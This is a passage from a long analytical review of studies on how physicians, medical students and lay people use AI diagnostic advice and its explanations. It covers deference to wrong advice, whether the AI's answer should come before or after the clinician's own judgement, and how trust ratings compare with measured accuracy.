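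The preprint and its supplement don't report how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers could have calculated this, because participants typed their diagnoses before and after seeing the advice. The preprint and supplement do include examples of photographs on which physicians followed the AI to a wrong answer.

The physicians were reluctant to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although copying the AI would have made it right about 79% of the time. The right diagnosis was among the three they listed about 60% of the time, so they put it second or third in roughly 27% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% without AI. Many apparently kept their own diagnosis at the top and added the AI's below it.

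That is a sensible way to use advice one can't check, and it limits the damage when the advice is wrong. But it means the physicians may have stayed steady more because they were generally reluctant to give up their first answer than because they could recognise the AI's mistakes. The lay people couldn't use the advice this way because they had to choose between two answers.

### Who counts as deferential

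Xu and colleagues also classified each participant as deferential or non-deferential. Deferential participants gave right answers only when the AI was right, while non-deferential participants got at least one case right when the AI was wrong. Each lay person saw two cases where the AI was wrong, and each physician saw two or three.

A physician who ignores the AI completely can still count as deferential by getting two difficult cases wrong. If that physician is right 11.5% of the time, the chance of missing both is 78% (0.885 squared). In the physicians' task, the label "deferential" depends at least as much on diagnostic skill as on willingness to follow advice.

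This complicates another finding, that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential group scored 65.8% alone and the others 72.5%. The researchers infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the definition of deferential could produce a gap this large on its own. In a group where everyone is equally skilled, has an even chance on each of the two cases the AI gets wrong, and never changes an answer, a quarter would miss both cases and count as deferential. The others would average 1.33 right answers on those two cases, which would put them 11 percentage points ahead over all 12 photographs. That is larger than the study's gap of 6.7 points, even though nobody in this group deferred to the AI.

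### Evidence that expertise protects

The comparison between physicians and medical students is fairer than the one between physicians and lay people, because both groups did the same task. The students' accuracy depended more on whether the AI's advice was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. Both differences were statistically significant. Expertise may have protected people from wrong advice, but the same differences would also appear if experts simply got more of the difficult cases right.

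The supplement to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* doesn't show a steady trend with experience, although the paper says that the physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, the share of deferential participants was 4.0 percentage points lower among those with 5 to 10 years, 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20, and 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20. The 4.0-point and 3.1-point differences were not significant.

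Xu, the study's lead author, gives Zewe a plausible reason why expertise would help. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against her training, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. Someone who has seen hundreds of eczema cases may notice that a text about "scaly patches" would fit several diseases.

But this protection depends on how well the clinician knows the disease, and these physicians usually had the wrong diagnosis in mind. Earlier studies also give little reason to think a medical degree is enough. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, rearranged probabilities misled even people with more than ten years of practice. The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasons followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses.

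### Confidence and accuracy

Text seemed to make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The two were moderately correlated among physicians who saw text (0.49) but almost uncorrelated without AI (0.08), a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence and accuracy also agreed better with text than with the other three forms, but text had the opposite effect among lay people.

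The correlation's p value of 0.01 implies only about 26 data points, which suggests one for each physician rather than one for each diagnosis. If so, it shows that the more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, but not that any of them could tell which of their own answers to doubt, which is what matters for a patient. It therefore probably doesn't support Digital Health Insights' interpretation that the physicians had a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious.

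A correlation also doesn't measure overconfidence. It would be perfect even if every physician were exactly 40 points too confident, because the more accurate ones would still be more confident. Text raised the physicians' confidence by 3.5 points, the largest increase of the four forms, but improved their accuracy the least. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about the case, but they didn't measure how carefully anyone read it.

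### Showing the AI's advice first

Whether people first judged a case before or after seeing the AI's advice made almost no difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who judged first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the advice first, and physicians who judged first were 2.0 points less accurate, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

Equal averages could still hide a difference in how much people depended on the AI, so the researchers also compared the shares of deferential participants. Among lay people, the share was about 8 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among physicians who saw text, it was 19 points higher, or 12 after adjusting for differences between the groups. None of these increases was statistically significant. Columbia DBMI still describes physicians who saw the advice first as noticeably more likely to defer, and the preprint's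 abstract says that this order led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The figures are consistent with these claims but don't establish them, and they rely on the same doubtful definition of deference.

When lay people saw the AI's advice first and then reconsidered their answers with it hidden, their accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. A hospital therefore can't expect a doctor to form an independent opinion after seeing the AI's answer.

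For this reason, the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. A clinician who has written down "eczema" can compare it with the AI's advice, and if the two disagree, she knows the case needs a second look. If she sees "lymphoma" first, she may interpret an ambiguous patch of skin as lymphoma and never consider eczema. Zewe describes a version in which the AI suggests other conditions to consider after the clinician commits, which would widen the search rather than settle the diagnosis.

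Committing to an answer first can also make people reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the two orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI marked each finding as present or absent and gave a confidence score. Radiologists who had to record their own answers first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed an answer after seeing that the AI disagreed, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when it did. They also found the AI less useful.

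Radiologists who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's therefore followed less of its advice, both good and bad. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answer first followed enough of its mistakes that they did only marginally better than those who committed first. The order mattered least for critical or life-threatening findings, where the radiologists apparently made up their own minds either way. Recording an answer first didn't take more time.

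### When early advice helps

A trial with a stronger AI somewhat supports showing the AI's advice first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians written descriptions of real patients and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first worked out an answer with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then consulted the AI and could revise their answer.

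Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they used it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient, the group that used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

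GPT-4 alone scored 87%, above the physicians' 75%, so giving its advice more weight was likely to raise the average score. The scores don't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so they can't show whether early advice made the AI's mistakes more harmful. The same order could be worse with a weaker AI.

The group that went second may also have received worse advice, because these physicians pasted their own answers into the chat with the case. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering those answers, but in the transcripts it didn't seem to keep the two apart. If so, physicians with a wrong first idea may have got a second opinion biased towards it, much as wrong hints swayed the models that took medical exams.

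A doctor can avoid this by writing down her diagnosis, giving the model only the facts of the case, and comparing the two answers afterwards. She keeps the benefit of having thought first, and her diagnosis can't influence the model's answer. Everett and colleagues didn't test this separately, though a few participants did it by accident when they forgot to paste in their answers.

### Light and dark skin

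The researchers trained their models to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, and half the photographs in each task showed dark skin. With AI, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin shrank from 3.3 points to 1.7 for lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians. The change was not statistically significant in either group, although Zewe calls the reduction significant.

A fair model may not narrow the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin if it is often wrong. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians also diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The gap shrank when physicians used an AI that was 84% accurate but grew when they used one that was 47% accurate. The physicians' model in Xu's study had about the same accuracy as the weaker AI before the researchers selected its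 photographs.

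## What clinicians say they understand and trust, and how far decisions follow

In many studies of explanations, researchers ask clinicians which form they prefer, how much they trust the AI or whether they would use it, or record how often clinicians accept its advice. They do not count right and wrong diagnoses. This makes the studies cheaper, because nobody has to establish the correct answer for each case, but the results do not show whether patients would be better off.

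### Accepting advice about blood products

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians experienced in ordering blood products before operations. They made a decision about each prepared case, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. The advice showed either the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart of what each factor had contributed, or the result with both the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. Each form covered six cases, and the researchers varied their order.

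Doctors accepted the advice more when they saw the clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or the result and chart. Greater acceptance was associated with higher ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability.

The trial measured acceptance and ratings, so it shows that the clinical explanation was more persuasive, but not whether it led to better decisions. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends four, and she settles on three after reading its explanation. The extra unit is useful if the patient bleeds heavily and unnecessary if two would have been enough, but her acceptance of the advice is the same in both cases.

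The third form also contained everything in the second, so the trial can't show whether doctors still had any use for the chart once they could read the explanation.

### Three ways to explain a warning

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to compare three types of explanation for a neural network that predicts whether a patient on a hospital ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

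An attribution explanation, such as SHAP, scores each measurement by how much it raised or lowered the prediction. In the paper's example, the oxygen a patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission raised the predicted risk far more than the average measurement did.

A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the patient's data that would alter the prediction. For example, the model would no longer have placed the patient in the top 5% by risk if the data had shown a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less oxygen and higher blood pressure.

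A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same. For example, if the patient's lactate was above 1.4, and her heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply were above certain levels a few hours later, the model would probably still place her in the top 5% whatever her other measurements were.

Each participant looked at the data of five invented patients and listed the five signs that best indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise the list after each one. They also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

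| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of five signs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution's lead was statistically significant on all four measures, but it was only about a fifth of a point in the ratings. When participants rated the three types again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

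The last row may favour attribution because the attribution displays showed five to seven measurements with a score for each, which is almost the answer to the question of which five signs matter most. The other two types showed fewer than four measurements on average.

Brown and colleagues' study can't support their argument that explanations can improve decisions by pointing out important features, because it had no correct list to compare the participants' lists with. A change could have been an improvement or a step towards one of the model's mistakes. The model also classified all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician on the team had checked that they looked high-risk, so extra trust in its warnings was never misplaced. The researchers recommend attribution as the main form of explanation for hospitals, which is sound advice as far as clinicians' preferences go, at least for this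 kind of model.

Of the 39 clinicians, 30 preferred short explanations that showed only the few most important features. Eighteen wanted more than one type of explanation together.

### Willing to adopt the AI, slow to change a decision

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) recorded the opinions and decisions of ten radiologists from eight UK institutions. The radiologists used PET-CT scans, which show the body's structure and how active its tissues are, to determine how far lung cancers had spread. They staged each cancer without AI, then saw an AI recommendation, then an explanation, and could revise the stage after each.

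Each radiologist saw one case at each of three levels of explanation. The simplest was a heat map. The next used plots to show general concepts the AI had supposedly learned from its training data, and the deepest was a decision tree that showed the AI's staging logic step by step. A consultant radiologist had prepared all the recommendations and explanations, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to provoke disagreement.

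All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt an AI with heat maps than one without explanations. Nine said the same of the concept plots and eight of the decision trees. But they revised a stage once in about 30 chances after seeing an explanation. The researchers suggest that the recommendation alone often showed which lesions the AI had counted, leaving the explanation little to add.

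Radiologists also rated all three levels as significantly useful, but the researchers tested only whether the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were above 1, the lowest possible answer. An explanation could pass this test if most radiologists found it slightly useful.

The interviews showed that radiologists often blamed the explanation when it exposed faulty logic in the AI, such as an oversimplified rule about a lesion's distance from the main tumour. This affected the concept plots most, and they ranked last. An explanation may therefore get bad ratings for revealing a model's weaknesses, which is what it should do, and a developer who follows the ratings would remove it.

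Trust can also fall without any visible effect on decisions. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) had 20 radiologists look for lung nodules on seven CT scans each, first alone and then with AI. Everyone saw which nodules the AI had found, whether it classified them as malignant and its confidence level. Half also saw an explanation listing each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location.

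Trust in the AI fell significantly among radiologists who saw the explanations, but they did not differ significantly from those who did not see them in how often they changed their assessments. The loss of trust may have been justified, because even at its highest confidence the AI was right about only 38% of the nodules it called malignant. The explanations did not show the AI's reasoning, because two radiologists had written them by hand.

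Across both groups, the AI changed radiologists' confidence more often than their findings. Their confidence in the nodules they had reported changed in 82 of 140 readings, usually upwards, while the number of nodules changed in 27 and the advice on follow-up in 12.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasing amounts of explanation for breast cancer predictions. More explanation didn't always improve the clinicians' trust or their diagnostic performance.

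### The same explanation as a chart and as text

Clinicians may prefer a written explanation because its content is more useful than a chart's, or because they find sentences easier to read. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effects of content and format. They used QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk from symptoms and risk factors, and tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

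One explanation was a SHAP chart. The other used a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which resets one factor at a time to a healthy baseline value and records how far the predicted risk falls. Participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as either a chart or a list of sentences.

One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, her predicted risk would be about 1.1%, so that symptom got a score of 30.8 percentage points. Her age got 28.7 and her indigestion 22.1. The six displayed scores added up to 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk, because the factors reinforce each other and removing any one of them removes much of the risk. SHAP avoids this by dividing the factors' combined effect among them.

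The wording was also ambiguous. Participants read that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", which could just as well mean a rise from about 24% to 32%. According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, health professionals prefer whole-number percentages and are confused by decimals and by outputs that don't add up to 100%.

Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood each explanation. They then tried to pick the correct description of what its percentages meant from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The percentages in the last two rows are converted from the odds in the paper.

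| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding: SHAP chart | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 chart | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Felt understanding: Occlusion-1 text | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Chose the right meaning: SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the right meaning: Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

Only the medical students did clearly better than guessing, and only with Occlusion-1. Members of the public felt they understood the text best, but they were no better than chance at saying what Occlusion-1's numbers meant.

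The participants had been paying attention, though. When asked which factor mattered most, 72% of the public and 86% of the students were right for at least three of their four patients. Most people could find the biggest number without knowing what it measured. A doctor who also didn't know might tell a patient that her smoking accounts for 18% of her risk, which is not what the number means in either method.

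Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. This fits the responses from the public, who said they understood the text better than a chart of the same information, but not those from the students, who rated the two about equally. The experiment also only partly separates the effects of format and content, because it had no written version of SHAP, which the researchers thought any short text would misrepresent.

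Text also made people feel better informed in other studies. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts from several fields, with and without a description written by a language model that was given the chart. On five-point scales, the description raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The study didn't test whether they had understood the charts correctly. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, participants rated generated text as clearer than raw SHAP data (8.09 against 6.39), but the two systems also differed in other ways.

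### Ratings of a weak model

Clinicians can like an explanation even when the model it explains is of little use. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 US clinicians, mostly nurses, about a model that predicts from admission notes whether a patient will die in hospital. The model was right about 88% of the time. About 90% of the patients in the test data survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been slightly more accurate, though it would have missed every death.

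The clinicians compared four displays. Two of them highlighted words in the notes, one showed the three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome, and one gave reasons written by GPT-4 for and against the prediction. Fifteen participants ranked the written reasons first, and 12 ranked the better of the two word displays first. The display of similar patients came last for use in practice, although more participants said that it increased trust than said so of the highlighted words.

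The researchers had checked that the examples contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant, so the ratings apply to explanations at their best. No one made a decision about a patient, and a hospital could not have used the ratings to spot problems with the model.

Clinicians also disagree about what makes a display useful. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), participants rated AI treatment recommendations as more or less useful depending on how they were displayed. Some found it reassuring to see what other clinicians had done in similar cases, but others worried that this would steer novices towards common mistakes.

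### A chat assistant against a dashboard

A conversational assistant lets clinicians ask for the explanation they want instead of searching for it on a screen of charts. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared such an assistant with a standard dashboard. Both explained the same heart disease model using SHAP, counterfactuals, and a what-if tool that shows how the prediction changes when the user alters a patient's data.

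In the assistant, a language model turns a typed question into a command, other software runs the command, and a fixed template displays the result. The language model never receives the result, so it can't misreport it, but it also can't interpret it for the user.

The researchers excluded five of the ten participants because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation, which left five health professionals and students. They rated the assistant higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. Median ratings for trust and likely future use were equal. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces the same on everything.

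Participants did better with the assistant on one task, which was finding the factor that contributed most to a single patient's prediction. Four of the five got it right with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard showed that ranking beside the patient's own. A doctor who made this mistake might attribute a patient's risk to a factor that hardly affected it.

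But the assistant also confused one participant, who, when asked which model made the predictions, named Gemini, the language model that ran the chat. The predictions came from a small decision tree that was right 80% of the time. Someone who confuses the two might trust the predictions because the chat is fluent. With five participants, the study is useful mainly for identifying problems to look for in a larger one. All three people interviewed wanted a tool that combined the assistant and the dashboard.

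### Nobody asked clinicians to predict the model

None of these studies asked clinicians to predict the model's output for a new case, which is the strict test of understanding. Most relied on self-reports. Rago and colleagues tested whether participants knew what the numbers meant, which is necessary but not sufficient for predicting the model's output.

The heart disease study came close, since participants had to say how a prediction would change if one of the patient's values were different. All five answered correctly on both interfaces, but both included the what-if tool, so participants could get the answer by running the model instead of predicting it.

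The test would be fairly easy to add to a study like the one of ward patients. After a nurse has seen several patients with explanations, the researchers could show her a new one without the model's output and ask whether the model would place this patient in the top 5%, then ask again with a higher heart rate. If nurses who had seen counterfactuals predicted the output more accurately than nurses who had seen attributions, they would have learned more about the model from counterfactuals, whichever type they preferred.

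### Clinicians want reasons when they disagree

In interviews, clinicians often say they would consult an explanation when the AI surprises them. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers, from physicians to social workers, about a prototype that predicts treatment failure. One said they might open the explanation if "my feeling does not agree with the AI generator", but probably wouldn't if the two matched.

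*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the development of a system to predict cerebral palsy. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical details of how the model worked. But when an early version gave a patient a 1% risk, which matched the clinicians' own conclusion, the clinician they were working with didn't ask for any. After watching clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying parts of a recording, the developers concluded that the system should mark the parts with the highest predicted risk, so that clinicians could rewatch them and judge for themselves.

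The PET-CT study gives this some support. Heat maps and decision trees changed radiologists' confidence only when they had disagreed with the AI.

Showing explanations on request would save time, but a doctor has no reason to open one if she and the AI make the same mistake, or if she saw the AI's answer first and adopted it without forming her own. These are the situations in which a warning would help her most. This is another reason to have clinicians record their own judgement first, as Xu and colleagues recommend, because the software could then detect a disagreement.

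Clinicians also say they trust an AI more when its reasons match their own. A heart specialist in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* approved of a SHAP chart because the blood test at the top was the one the specialist would have guessed. Measured trust depends much less on such matches. Chanda and colleagues compared clinicians' reasons for a melanoma diagnosis with the AI's reasons in cases where both had reached the same diagnosis. The correlation between this overlap and trust was 0.09, which is statistically significant but close to zero.

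Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* raised this problem with critical care clinicians in Australia. A doctor who opens an explanation to settle a disagreement would usually see only one method's output, and wouldn't know that another method might have given a different reason.

Some of the HIV clinicians also wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk of treatment failure, with 15% of that risk due to homelessness, and said that social workers could then look for housing. Housing may well help such a patient, but the explanation can't show that it would, because the 15% describes only how homelessness moved the model's prediction, as with the lactate bar in the sepsis example. Clinicians who read attributions as a list of causes could end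 up working on the wrong problem.

### Opinions about systems nobody has used

Some surveys ask people how far they would trust AI systems they have never used. In one, reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), accuracy mattered more than any other attribute when people chose between AI-assisted medical visits. The doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* had worked with an AI tool for chest X-rays. They also asked about its sensitivity and specificity, and some found its high sensitivity reassuring. But people who say accuracy matters may still make little use of the figures. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, information about an AI's performance did not change how doctors training in general practice used it.

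Ratings of hypothetical systems are useful for learning what would deter clinicians and where they would hesitate. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. A hospital could reasonably decide from this to introduce AI on the wards first. In the same survey, 79% said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, and 79% were concerned about overreliance.

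Survey answers can't predict what clinicians will do with a particular piece of advice, partly because a survey doesn't show them when the AI has been wrong. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* distinguishes perceived usefulness, which helps establish trust at first, from learned usefulness, which sustains it over time. A survey about a system that respondents haven't used can measure only perceived usefulness.

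### Opinions next to performance

Several of the experiments in earlier sections also asked participants for their opinions, so their ratings can be set against their results.

| Experiment | What participants said | How they performed |
|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues, chest X-rays | Text had the best average rank | Accuracy was lowest with text when the advice was wrong |
| Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, chest X-rays | Usefulness ratings did not change with the form of explanation | With right advice, accuracy was 7.5 points higher with boxes than with examples |
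| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology cases | They rated the forms of text as similarly helpful | Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasons than with a plain answer |
| Chanda and colleagues, moles | Trust rose from 6.7 to 7.0 with explanations | Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which could be chance |
| Nicolson and colleagues, fetal scans | Some found the prototypes helpful and others did not | Those who found them helpful tended to improve |

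Participants' opinions of the explanations matched their performance only in the last experiment, which had ten participants. In the other experiments, people preferred a form that made them more likely to be misled by wrong advice, or saw little difference between forms that produced quite different results. Most participants never learned which of their answers were right, so they had to judge an explanation by how it felt to use.

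Rago and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how well people said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected their behaviour. They also describe a study in which family doctors who saw QCancer's risk estimates changed their inclination to refer a patient in 26% of cases but switched their decision in only 3%. The changes brought decisions closer to the guidelines, so they were probably improvements. In a follow-up, a chart of each factor's weight did not increase trust in the tool or use of it.

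The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' attitudes towards AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. It also found that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A hospital that chooses the most trusted form of explanation can therefore expect its doctors to follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong.
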